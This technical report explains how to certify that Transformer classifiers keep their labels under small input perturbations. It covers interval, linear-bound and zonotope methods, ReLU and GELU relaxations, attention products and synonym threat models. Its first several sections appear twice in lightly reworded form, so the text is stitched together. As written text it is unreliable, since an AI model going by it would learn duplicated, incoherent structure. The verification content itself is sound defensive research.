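# Certifying the robustness of Transformer classifiers, component by component

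## What a certificate proves and how sets are pushed through a network

Robustness certification is the branch of neural network verification that deals with whether a classifier keeps its answer when someone alters its input slightly. A classifier takes an input, such as a film review or a photograph, and returns a label, such as "positive" or "cat". Since about 2013 researchers have known that small, deliberately chosen changes can flip that label, even when a person would notice no difference. Testing many altered inputs may reveal such a flip but cannot show that none exists, because even a tiny neighbourhood in a space of real-valued vectors contains infinitely many points. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the label stays the same for every input in a stated neighbourhood, called the perturbation set.

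The classifiers here are Transformers, neural networks built on self-attention, an operation in which every position of a sequence collects a weighted average of information from the other positions. The verification literature also uses the term "abstract transformer" for a rule that takes a set of possible inputs to an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and returns a set containing every possible output. That term comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving things about computer programs without running them, and is unrelated to the neural network architecture. In this report, "Transformer" with a capital T always refers to the architecture. Certifying a Transformer requires one abstract transformer for each kind of operation inside it.

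### The verification problem

Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave the first verification method for Transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and stated the problem for a sentiment classifier. A sentence enters the network as a list of vectors, one per word. An adversary may move only the vectors at certain positions, each by a distance of at most r. The perturbation set S contains every list of vectors the adversary can produce. The norm determines how distance is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

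The network computes one score per class. The margin is the score of the correct class c minus the score of a rival class k, and the thing to prove is

min over X in S of ( score of c at X − score of k at X ) > 0.

With more than two classes, the inequality has to hold for every rival class. A proven positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to establish it, and most work on certification consists of finding lower bounds that are not too far below the minimum. Repeating the computation with larger and smaller r gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which a given verifier proves the label constant. The certified radius therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a better proof method can raise it without changing the network's weights.

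An algorithm can in principle compute the minimum exactly for some networks. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) prove that verification is decidable for networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which returns max(0, x). The proof translates the network into a statement built from linear inequalities over the real numbers, and an algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true. Each ReLU adds the condition that either its input is at most zero and its output is zero, or its input is positive and its output equals its input.

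The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A hundred ReLUs that could each be active or inactive allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network, so a fast algorithm for all instances would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

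Attention is another source of computational hardness. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied a single attention head, which compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others. If the query can vary and the tokens range over boxes, finding the head's worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time.

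### Sound, and usually incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that can be misclassified within the perturbation set. It is complete if it also certifies every robust input, and incomplete if it may miss some. Complete verifiers either pass the whole problem to a solver for logical or mixed-integer constraints or use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Incomplete verifiers accept a looser lower bound in exchange for speed. A positive bound still proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive, because an adversarial input may exist or the bound may be too loose. Ataei points out that earlier verifiers for attention do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true values, so a user cannot tell whether a weak certificate is due to loose bounds or a fragile model.

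The best current tools blend the two approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won first place. This verifier computes fast incomplete bounds on linear functions, then applies branch and bound where those bounds are inconclusive. The competition's scoring suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than an inconclusive one, since a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

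Soundness proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can change the verdict for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary. They add that fixing the software version makes such verdicts reproducible, though they still depend on the implementation. A proof can also account for the rounding. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues did this in their verifier DeepZ by replacing every coefficient with a small interval and rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. Most published derivations, including the ones below, leave the rounding out.

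### From one operation to a whole network

A computer cannot store an infinite set point by point, so it stores a description d of the set, for instance two endpoints. Write γ(d) for the set of points that d describes, T for an operation of the network and T# for its abstract transformer. The rule T# is sound when

T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d)),

that is, when the set described after the step contains everything the real operation can produce from the set described before it. Sound rules compose. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), cited here as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), uses this to build an abstract transformer for a whole network out of rules for its basic operations.

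## What a certificate proves and how sets are pushed through a network

Robustness certification is the branch of neural network verification concerned with whether a classifier keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. A classifier assigns a label, such as "positive" or "cat", to an input, such as a film review or a photograph. Since about 2013 researchers have known that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can change the label, even when a person would notice no difference. Testing many altered inputs may reveal such a change but cannot rule one out, because even a tiny neighbourhood in a space of real-valued vectors contains infinitely many points. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the label stays the same for every input in a stated neighbourhood, called the perturbation set.

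The classifiers in this report are Transformers, neural networks built on self-attention, an operation in which every position of a sequence collects a weighted average of information from the sequence. The verification literature also uses the unrelated term "abstract transformer" for a rule that takes a set of possible inputs to an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and returns a set containing every possible output. The term comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving things about computer programs without running them, and it also applies to networks without attention. We capitalize "Transformer" only when we mean the architecture. Certifying a Transformer takes one abstract transformer for each kind of operation inside it.

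### The verification problem

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first verification method for this architecture and stated the problem for a sentiment classifier. A sentence enters the network as a list of vectors, one per word. An adversary may move only the vectors at certain positions, each by a distance of at most r. The perturbation set S contains every list of vectors the adversary can produce. The norm determines how distance is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

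The network computes one score per class. The margin is the score of the correct class c minus the score of a rival class k, and the thing to prove is

min over X in S of ( score of c at X − score of k at X ) > 0.

With more than two classes, the inequality has to hold for every rival class. A proven positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to establish it, and most of the work on certification consists of finding lower bounds close to the minimum. Repeating the computation with larger and smaller r gives the certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which a given verifier proves the label constant. The certified radius therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a better proof method can raise it without changing the network's weights.

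Computing the minimum exactly is possible in principle for some networks. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that verification is decidable for networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which returns max(0, x). The proof translates the network into a formula built from linear inequalities over the real numbers, and an algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true. Each ReLU adds the condition that either its input is at most zero and its output is zero, or its input is positive and its output equals its input.

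Exact verification can be very slow. A hundred ReLUs that could each be active or inactive allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network. An algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

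Attention is a separate source of computational hardness. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, the unit that compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others. Finding the head's worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens if the query can vary and the tokens range over boxes, but the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time if the query is fixed.

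### Soundness and incompleteness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that the network can misclassify within the perturbation set. It is complete if it certifies every robust input, and incomplete if it may fail to certify some. Complete verifiers use a solver for logical or mixed-integer constraints, or they use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Incomplete verifiers are faster but produce a looser lower bound. A positive bound still proves robustness, but with a negative bound, an adversarial input may exist or the bound may simply be too loose. As Ataei points out, the earlier verifiers for attention have no guarantee on how far their bounds are from the true values, so a user can't tell whether a weak certificate reflects a loose bound or a fragile model.

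The strongest general-purpose tools combine the two approaches. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses both fast linear bounds and branch and bound, won the competition. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150, which suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than an inconclusive one.

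Soundness proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary, this difference can change the verdict on a claimed counterexample. One remedy is to account for the rounding inside the proof. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) does this in its verifier, DeepZ, by replacing every coefficient with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The derivations below use exact real arithmetic.

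### From one operation to a whole network

A computer cannot store an infinite set point by point, so it stores a description d of the set, for instance a pair of endpoints. Write γ(d) for the set of points that d describes, T for an operation of the network and T# for its abstract transformer. The rule T# is sound when

T(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(T#(d)).

A rule is sound if the set described after the step contains everything the real operation can produce from the set described before it. Applying sound rules in sequence gives a sound result, and *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) relies on this to build an abstract transformer for an entire network from rules for its basic operations. Researchers can therefore improve the rule for one operation without changing the others. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) demonstrates that soundness can be checked automatically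 for a range of such rules.

A drawback of composing rules is that looseness tends to build up with depth. If one rule returns a set that includes points the network could never produce, the next rule processes them along with the real ones. The rate of build-up depends mostly on the kind of set the verifier uses.

### Intervals

The simplest method bounds each number in the network by a lower and an upper value. It is called interval bound propagation, or the box domain, since the intervals together form a box. For a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the lower bound uses the lower end of xᵢ wherever wᵢ is positive and the upper end wherever wᵢ is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both endpoints, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

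Each of these rules gives the tightest possible interval for a single output when the inputs really do fill the box. The loss comes from what the intervals leave out, namely how the numbers depend on each other. Take two inputs a and b, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and a small network that computes

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b, and then h₁ + h₂.

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2a, so its true range is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives the correct range, [−2, 2], for both h₁ and h₂, but it gives [−4, 4] for their sum, which is twice as wide as the true range. The sum can't reach 4 because h₁ = 2 requires b = 1, while h₂ = 2 requires b = −1.

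In this example, additions alone cause the error, without any nonlinear function, and a Transformer layer contains thousands of weighted sums over shared inputs. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, interval certificates shrank by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer.

### Linear bounds, backward and forward

Linear relaxation keeps some of the missing information. It bounds each quantity from below and above by linear (strictly, affine) functions of earlier quantities instead of by constants. In the small network above, the verifier writes h₁ as a + b and h₂ as a − b, substitutes, and gets 2a. The two copies of b cancel, which gives the exact range [−2, 2]. Only nonlinear operations need approximation, because a weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear.

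At some point the verifier has to turn a linear function of the input back into a number. Over a ball of radius r around the original input x₀, the minimum of w·x has a closed form:

min of w·x = w·x₀ − r · D(w),

where D is the dual norm. For an ℓ2 ball, D(w) is the length of w. For an ℓ∞ ball it is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, and for an ℓ1 ball it is the largest absolute value among them. If the adversary can move several words, each within its own ball, the verifier subtracts one such term for every word.

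Verifiers carry out the substitution in two directions. Backward propagation starts from the quantity of interest, usually the margin, and works towards the input. Suppose the margin is at least the sum of wᵢhᵢ plus a constant, where the hᵢ are the values in some layer, and suppose each hᵢ lies between linear functions Lᵢ and Uᵢ of the layer before. The verifier then replaces hᵢ by Lᵢ where wᵢ is positive and by Uᵢ where wᵢ is negative:

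margin ≥ Σ (wᵢ > 0) wᵢLᵢ + Σ (wᵢ < 0) wᵢUᵢ + constant.

The right-hand side is a linear function of the earlier layer, so the same step can be repeated until only the input remains. To draw valid lines around a nonlinear function, the verifier first needs the range of that function's input. It therefore works through the network layer by layer and runs a backward pass from each layer whose range it needs, instead of running only one from the margin.

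Forward propagation instead starts at the input. Every quantity carries a lower and an upper linear function of the input, and each operation combines the functions it receives. This avoids the repeated passes, but it fixes both functions before accounting for how later layers use them. Suppose y lies between L and U, one branch of the network computes 2y, and a later layer subtracts y from the result. The forward method combines the lower function of 2y with the upper function of y, which gives a lower bound of 2L − U. The backward method first combines the coefficients on y, 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a lower bound of L. Since L is never above U, the backward bound is at least as good.

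Shi and colleagues found that a fully backward method certified larger perturbations than a fully forward one but took more than ten times as long. Their verifier therefore computes bounds forward through self-attention and backward elsewhere.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes record dependence by another route. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus a linear combination of noise symbols,

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ, with every εᵢ in [−1, 1],

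and different quantities can share the same symbols. Each symbol stands for one source of uncertainty, either from the input or from an approximation along the way. Geometrically the set is the image of a cube under a linear map and a shift. Reading off a range takes one pass over the coefficients, since the extreme values are c plus and minus |g₁| + … + |gₘ|. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to work by Girard in 2005 on systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, and its first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018.

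An example from *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) shows the effect of sharing a symbol between variables. Let x₁ = 1 − ½ε₁ − ½ε₃ and x₂ = 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂. Both range over [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for their sum. But ε₁ has opposite signs in x₁ and x₂, so it cancels when they are added. The sum is 2 + ½ε₂ − ½ε₃, which ranges over [1, 3].

Affine maps, meaning weighted sums plus a constant, are exact for zonotopes in general. Collect the coefficients in a matrix G, so that the vector of quantities is c + Gε, and apply the map with weights W and bias b:

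W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The right-hand side is a zonotope with a new centre and new coefficients on the same noise symbols, and it contains exactly the same points as the left-hand side. The 2y − y example also loses no precision here, because any approximation error inside y has its own symbol, which cancels with the rest. However, every approximation adds a symbol that later operations must process.

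Ordinary zonotopes fit an ℓ∞ perturbation perfectly, since the perturbation set is itself a cube. They fit an ℓ2 ball badly. The smallest enclosing cube with sides along the coordinate axes has corners at a distance of r√d from the centre in d dimensions, so for word vectors with 256 entries the corners lie 16 times further out than the adversary can go. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced the multi-norm zonotope to deal with this. It has two groups of noise symbols:

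x = c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ + g₁ε₁ + … + gₘεₘ.

The symbols φ describe the input perturbation and share one constraint, that the vector (φ₁, …, φₖ) has ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm at most 1. The symbols ε stand for approximation errors and each range over [−1, 1] independently, as before. The extreme values of x are c ± (D(a) + |g₁| + … + |gₘ|), with the same dual norm D as for linear bounds. If x = 3φ₁ + 4φ₂ under an ℓ2 constraint, then x reaches at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas it could reach 7 if φ₁ and φ₂ ranged over [−1, 1] independently. Affine maps stay exact, by the same calculation as above.

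### The ReLU on [−1, 3]

Except for intervals, the sets described so far pass through affine maps with little or no loss, and the approximation happens at the nonlinear operations. The easiest of these is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), with input x in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, then y = x on the whole range, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Both rules are exact. The remaining case is a range that contains zero in its interior, such as [−1, 3].

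On that range the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (3, 3). For the upper bound, the best straight line joins the two endpoints. Its slope is 3/4, which gives

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1).

The graph bends upwards, so it stays below this line everywhere in between. The gap is largest at x = 0, where the line has the value 0.75 and the ReLU is 0. For the lower bound take

y ≥ x,

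which is an equality for positive x and off by 1 at x = −1. These two lines form a complete abstract transformer for the ReLU on [−1, 3]. It is sound because every point of the graph lies between them.

The lower bound y ≥ αx is also sound for any slope α between 0 and 1, because the line y = αx stays below the graph. One way to choose α is to minimize the area between the lower and upper lines, which measures how many impossible points the relaxation includes. The area is 2 with α = 1 and 6 with the flat line α = 0. The steep line always gives the smaller area when the range reaches further above zero than below.

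A zonotope needs parallel lines, because it writes y as a multiple of x, plus a constant, plus a single new noise symbol. Singh and colleagues proved that the slope u/(u − l) minimises the enclosed area among such approximations. Here that slope is 0.75 and the rule becomes

y = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375 · ε_new.

Setting ε_new to 1 gives the upper line 0.75(x + 1), and −1 gives the lower line 0.75x. The area between them is 3, compared with 4 for parallel lines of slope 1 and 12 for slope 0. If x is 1 + 2ε₁, then y = 1.125 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.375ε_new, whose range is [−0.75, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 3]. The zonotope's range for y is looser, but it better captures how y changes with x. Which matters more depends on the network's later operations.

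The same is true of the lower line. Two margins that a network might compute from this ReLU are y + 0.2 and y − 0.5x + 0.6. The second could arise when x also reaches the output by a path that skips the ReLU. Both margins are positive for every x in [−1, 3], with true minima of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Lower line for y | Area up to 0.75(x + 1) | Bound on y + 0.2 | Bound on y − 0.5x + 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
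| 0 | 6 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.5x | 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| x | 2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

No single line certifies both margins. The line with the smallest area fails to certify y + 0.2, while the line with the largest area gives the exact answer. For the other margin, the flat line fails, and a line with an intermediate slope gives the exact answer.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, explain why the line with the smallest area may not be the best one for a proof. The area between a line and the function reflects the average gap over the whole range, but whether the proof succeeds depends on how loose the bounds are at the one input where the margin is smallest. Finding that input is as hard as the original problem, so a verifier cannot pick the right line in advance. With one ReLU it could try a few slopes and keep the best result,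 but the number of combinations multiplies with every further ReLU.

Verifiers can tune the slopes rather than fix them in advance. The winning competition tool treats them as parameters and improves the final bound by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound lower line, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid bound.

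## The classifier as a chain of operations: which are exact and which are not

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The network has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to produce the translation one word at a time. A classifier only has to produce a label, so it doesn't need the decoder. Shi and colleagues verified encoder-only classifiers, as did Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. An encoder is a fixed sequence of simple operations, and only the nonlinear ones need approximation.

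### From tokens to class scores

The input text is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token and stacks these vectors into an n × d matrix, with one row per position. It then adds a second n × d matrix, the positional encoding, whose rows depend only on the position, because attention alone does not account for word order. The sum, X, is the input to the first of N layers. Every layer takes an n × d matrix and returns one of the same shape. The original Transformer encoder has six layers with d = 512, while the classifiers in Shi and colleagues' main experiments have one to three layers with d = 256.

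A layer begins with self-attention, which multiplies X by three learned weight matrices (bias terms left out):

Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V.

Row i of Q, K and V holds the query, key and value of position i, respectively. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value is mixed into the first position's vector. In "not good", a strong match between the query of "good" and the key of "not" would mix much of the value of "not" into the vector for "good".

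The layer carries out this procedure H times in parallel, each time with its own smaller weight matrices of shape d × d_k, where d_k = d/H. Each copy is a head. A single head has only one set of weights for averaging the values, whereas several heads can draw on different positions for different kinds of information. One head computes

S = QKᵀ/√d_k (scores, n × n),

A = softmax(S) (attention weights, n × n),

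O = AV (output, n × d_k).

The entry S_ij is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because dot products grow in magnitude as d_k increases. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, and dividing by √d_k reduces the variance to 1.

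The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_i1) + … + exp(S_in)).

Suppose a position has scores of 0 and ln 3 for two tokens. The exponentials are 1 and 3 and their sum is 4, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If the tokens' values are 2 and 6, the head's output at that position is 0.25 · 2 + 0.75 · 6 = 5.

The layer places the outputs of the H heads side by side, which gives an n × d matrix again, and multiplies it by a further d × d weight matrix W_O. It then adds the original X, a step known as a residual connection, and normalises the result. A feed-forward network (FFN) follows, with its own residual connection and normalisation:

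Y = LN(X + Attention(X)),

X′ = LN(Y + FFN(Y)).

LN stands for layer normalisation, which acts on each row x separately:

LN(x) = g · (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + b.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d numbers in the row, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and g and b are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry. Shi and colleagues removed the division from most of their models because it made the certified bounds much looser.

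After the last layer, pooling reduces the n × d matrix to a vector of length d, for instance by taking the first row or averaging all rows. A linear classifier multiplies this vector by a weight matrix to produce one score per class.

Some Transformers normalise before each sub-layer instead of after it. Ataei studies GPT-2, a language model of this kind, whose layers compute

Y = X + Attention(LN(X)),

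X′ = Y + FFN(LN(Y)).

GPT-2 and the original design use the same operations, so a verifier can use the same abstract transformers for both. They differ in the direct path from a layer's input to its output. In GPT-2 this path contains only additions, while in the original design it also passes through two normalisations.

### The feed-forward network and GELU

The feed-forward network consists of two affine maps with a nonlinear function between them:

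FFN(y) = ReLU(yW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The matrix W₁ has shape d × m and W₂ has shape m × d, where m is usually larger than d. Shi and colleagues used m = 512, which is 2d in their model, and Vaswani and colleagues used m = 2,048, which is 4d in theirs. The network processes each row separately with the same weights, so no information moves between positions. A verifier can therefore treat it as n copies of an ordinary two-layer network and use the ReLU rules from the previous section unchanged.

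GPT-2 replaces the ReLU with the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most x. For large positive x the function is close to x, and for large negative x it is close to 0, as with the ReLU. Between these extremes it follows a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero and reaches its minimum of about −0.170 near x = −0.75.

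The dip makes even interval arithmetic more complicated for GELU than for ReLU. On the range [−1, 3], GELU is −0.159 and 2.996 at the endpoints, but the interval [−0.159, 2.996] is unsound because it leaves out GELU's minimum. A correct rule has to check whether the range contains the minimum point.

Linear bounds need similar care. For the upper bound on [−1, 3], the line through the two endpoints works, as it did for the ReLU. With the coefficients rounded up, it is

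GELU(x) ≤ 0.789(x + 1) − 0.158.

For the lower bound, the ReLU's line y = x is no longer valid, since GELU(x) is below x for every positive x. Another natural candidate is the tangent at the middle of the range, which lies below any function that bends upwards throughout. But GELU bends upwards only between −√2 and √2. The tangent at x = 1 reaches 3.008 at x = 3, where the function is only 2.996, so a verifier that used it could certify something false. A safe choice is

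GELU(x) ≥ 0.5x.

The inequality xΦ(x) ≥ x/2 holds for all x because the difference between the two sides is x(Φ(x) − 0.5), whose two factors always have the same sign. The line x/2 touches the curve only at zero. Tangents at other points can give tighter bounds if the verifier checks that they stay below the curve.

Unlike ReLU, GELU is not exactly linear on any range, so a verifier has to approximate every GELU whose input varies. The error is tiny when the input's whole range is far from zero.

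### Three classes of operation

Every step of the forward pass is an affine operation, a one-variable function or a product. A one-variable function, such as the exponential, takes a single uncertain number, while a product multiplies two different ones. Squaring a number or multiplying x by Φ(x) counts as a one-variable function because both factors depend on the same number.

Division does not need its own class because it can be treated as a reciprocal followed by a product. Shi and colleagues found it hard to bound x/y directly with planes, so they first bound 1/y and then the product of x and 1/y. Direct bounds are hard because x/y curves as y changes, so a plane can lie below it at all four corners of a rectangle of inputs and still cross it along an edge. For a product, checking the four corners is enough to show that a plane is a valid bound over the whole rectangle.

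The table applies these classes to the whole classifier. "Exact" means that zonotopes and backward linear bounds lose no precision at that step. Intervals can lose precision even at affine steps.

| Operation | Shape of the result | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the positional encoding | n × d | Affine | Exact |
| Computing queries, keys and values | n × d each, all heads together | Affine | Exact |
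| Scores, QKᵀ/√d_k | n × n per head | Product | Approximate |
| Exponentials of the scores | n × n per head | One variable | Approximate |
| Row sums of the exponentials | n per head | Affine | Exact |
| Reciprocals of the row sums | n per head | One variable | Approximate |
| Attention weights, exponential times reciprocal | n × n per head | Product | Approximate |
| Weighted values, AV | n × d_k per head | Product | Approximate |
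| Joining the heads and multiplying by W_O | n × d | Affine | Exact |
| Residual addition | n × d | Affine | Exact |
| Normalisation: subtracting the mean | n × d | Affine | Exact |
| Normalisation: squares | n × d | One variable | Approximate |
| Normalisation: square root and reciprocal | n each | One variable | Approximate |
| Normalisation: centred entry times reciprocal | n × d | Product | Approximate |
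| Normalisation: applying g and b | n × d | Affine | Exact |
| Feed-forward weights W₁ and W₂ | n × m, then n × d | Affine | Exact |
| ReLU | n × m | One variable | Exact unless the range crosses zero |
| GELU | n × m | One variable | Approximate |
| Pooling by first row or average | d | Affine | Exact |
| Linear classifier | One score per class | Affine | Exact |

The rows for softmax and normalisation split each function into elementary steps, as Shi and colleagues do. A verifier can also bound the softmax as a single function of n scores, which replaces several approximations with one.

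### How many approximations one layer needs

Shi and colleagues' main experiments used classifiers with d = 256, H = 4 and m = 512, and test sentences of up to 32 words. At 32 tokens, one layer contains the following nonlinear operations, not counting the final multiplication in each softmax or any division in the normalisation.

| Operation | Formula | Number in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Products in QKᵀ | n²d | 262,144 |
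| Products in AV | n²d | 262,144 |
| Exponentials | Hn² | 4,096 |
| Softmax denominators | Hn | 128 |
| ReLUs | nm | 16,384 |

The two matrix multiplications in attention together contain 524,288 products, or 32 for every ReLU. Liu and colleagues also identify these products as the most frequent nonlinear operation in a Transformer. Turning the exponentials into attention weights takes another 4,096 products. If the model's two normalisations divide by the standard deviation, they add 16,384 squares, 64 square roots, 64 reciprocals and 16,384 products.

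Even so, most of the layer's arithmetic is exact. The layer has 16,777,216 multiplications by fixed weights, 32 times the number of products in the two attention multiplications. The attention products make up a larger share as sentences get longer, because they grow with the square of n, while the multiplications by fixed weights grow in proportion to n. Doubling the sentence length to 64 tokens quadruples the number of attention products but only doubles the number of ReLUs.

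These counts do not measure how much each operation reduces the certified radius. There are only 128 softmax denominators, but a loose bound on one loosens the bounds on all 32 attention weights in its row.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

In a plain feed-forward network, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one of its factors. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and the adversary can influence both factors of each product at once. Shi and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity.

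A small example shows why the affine rules no longer apply. Let a query entry be q = 2 + ε₁ and a key entry be k = 3 + ε₂, each with its own noise symbol. Their product is

qk = 6 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

The first three terms form a zonotope, but the last term multiplies two noise symbols, which a zonotope cannot represent. The verifier has to replace that term with a linear expression that covers all its possible values. If the key were fixed at 3, the product would be 6 + 3ε₁, which needs no approximation.

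If both uncertainties become ten times smaller, the linear terms also become ten times smaller, but the troublesome product of the two symbols becomes a hundred times smaller. Ataei proves that, similarly, the part of a whole attention score that depends jointly on the query and the key shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. This helps less in deeper layers, because the ranges there are usually wider than at the input.

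### Every position depends on every other

The second difference from a plain feed-forward network is that attention's output at one position depends on the inputs at all positions, which Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. Vaswani and colleagues chose self-attention partly because it helps the model learn relations between distant words. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and needs many steps to carry information from the first word to the last, while self-attention connects them in one. In verification, the same connections spread uncertainty from one word to the whole sentence.

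If the 32-token layer counted above is the first attention layer and the adversary can change only one word, only that word's row of the input is uncertain. A query–key product then has two uncertain factors only where that word's query is multiplied by its own key, so only 256 of the 262,144 products in QKᵀ need to be approximated. The others are affine because at least one factor is fixed.

The changed word's key also enters one score in each of the other rows, so all 128 softmax denominators become uncertain, which makes all the attention weights uncertain too. The values are still fixed everywhere except at the changed word, so 8,192 of the products in AV have two uncertain factors. After this step, every row of the matrix is uncertain, so any of the 16,384 ReLUs may need an approximation. From the second layer on, all 524,288 attention products may need one too.

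GPT-2's causal mask limits the spread by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A change to one word then affects only that word's row and the rows after it, so a change to the first word still affects every row.

Backward propagation also takes more computation when positions depend on each other. To carry bounds back through attention, the verifier needs a separate coefficient matrix for every pair of output and input positions, or 1,024 matrices for 32 tokens. The feed-forward network requires only 32, because each output row depends only on the input row at the same position. Shi and colleagues avoid the larger number by propagating bounds forward through attention, so each bound needs coefficients only for the words that the adversary can change.

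## Embedding and positional encoding: where the perturbation enters

A text classifier looks up each token's vector in a fixed table, so an adversary who edits the text can only swap one row for another. The examples below treat each word as a single token. No word lies partway between "good" and "great", so text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The abstract transformers described so far work on continuous sets of vectors, so a verifier has to choose one of these sets to represent the possible edits.

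### Balls and synonym sets

In one common threat model, the adversary can move the vector at each chosen position anywhere within a ball of radius r around the original. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues let the adversary move one or two vectors and computed a certified radius for every possible choice of positions. There were up to 32 choices for one position in their longest sentences, and up to 120 for two positions in sentences of at most 16 words. *GaLileo*, a later method based on linear relaxation, also certifies perturbations of several words.

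*Cert-RNN*, a verifier for recurrent networks, writes an ℓ∞ ball as a zonotope centred on the original embedding. Each entry of the embedding has its own noise symbol, with the size of the perturbation as its coefficient.

The other common threat model gives each word a list of permitted replacements. *S-GBT* (2026) defines the list S(w) as the k nearest neighbours of w within a fixed Euclidean distance in an embedding space. The adversary may keep each word or replace it with any word on its list, independently of the other positions. This threat model is closer to what an attacker can do to real text. Mhadhbi and Althoff (2025) give toxicity detection as a case where it would be a safety problem if a synonym substitution changed the prediction.

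The certificate is only as meaningful as the lists of allowed replacements. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) therefore uses a word's eight nearest neighbours in a "counter-fitted" space, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It then removes any replacement that lowers the sentence's log-likelihood under a language model by more than 5.0. With natural logarithms, this allows a replacement to make the sentence up to about 148 times less probable.

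Even counter-fitted neighbours can be poor synonyms. A table in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists "Dated", "Days" and the Spanish word "Sobre" among the candidates from such a space for the word "On". A model may therefore fail certification because it is sensitive to a replacement that is not a real synonym. A certificate also does not cover good synonyms that are missing from the list.

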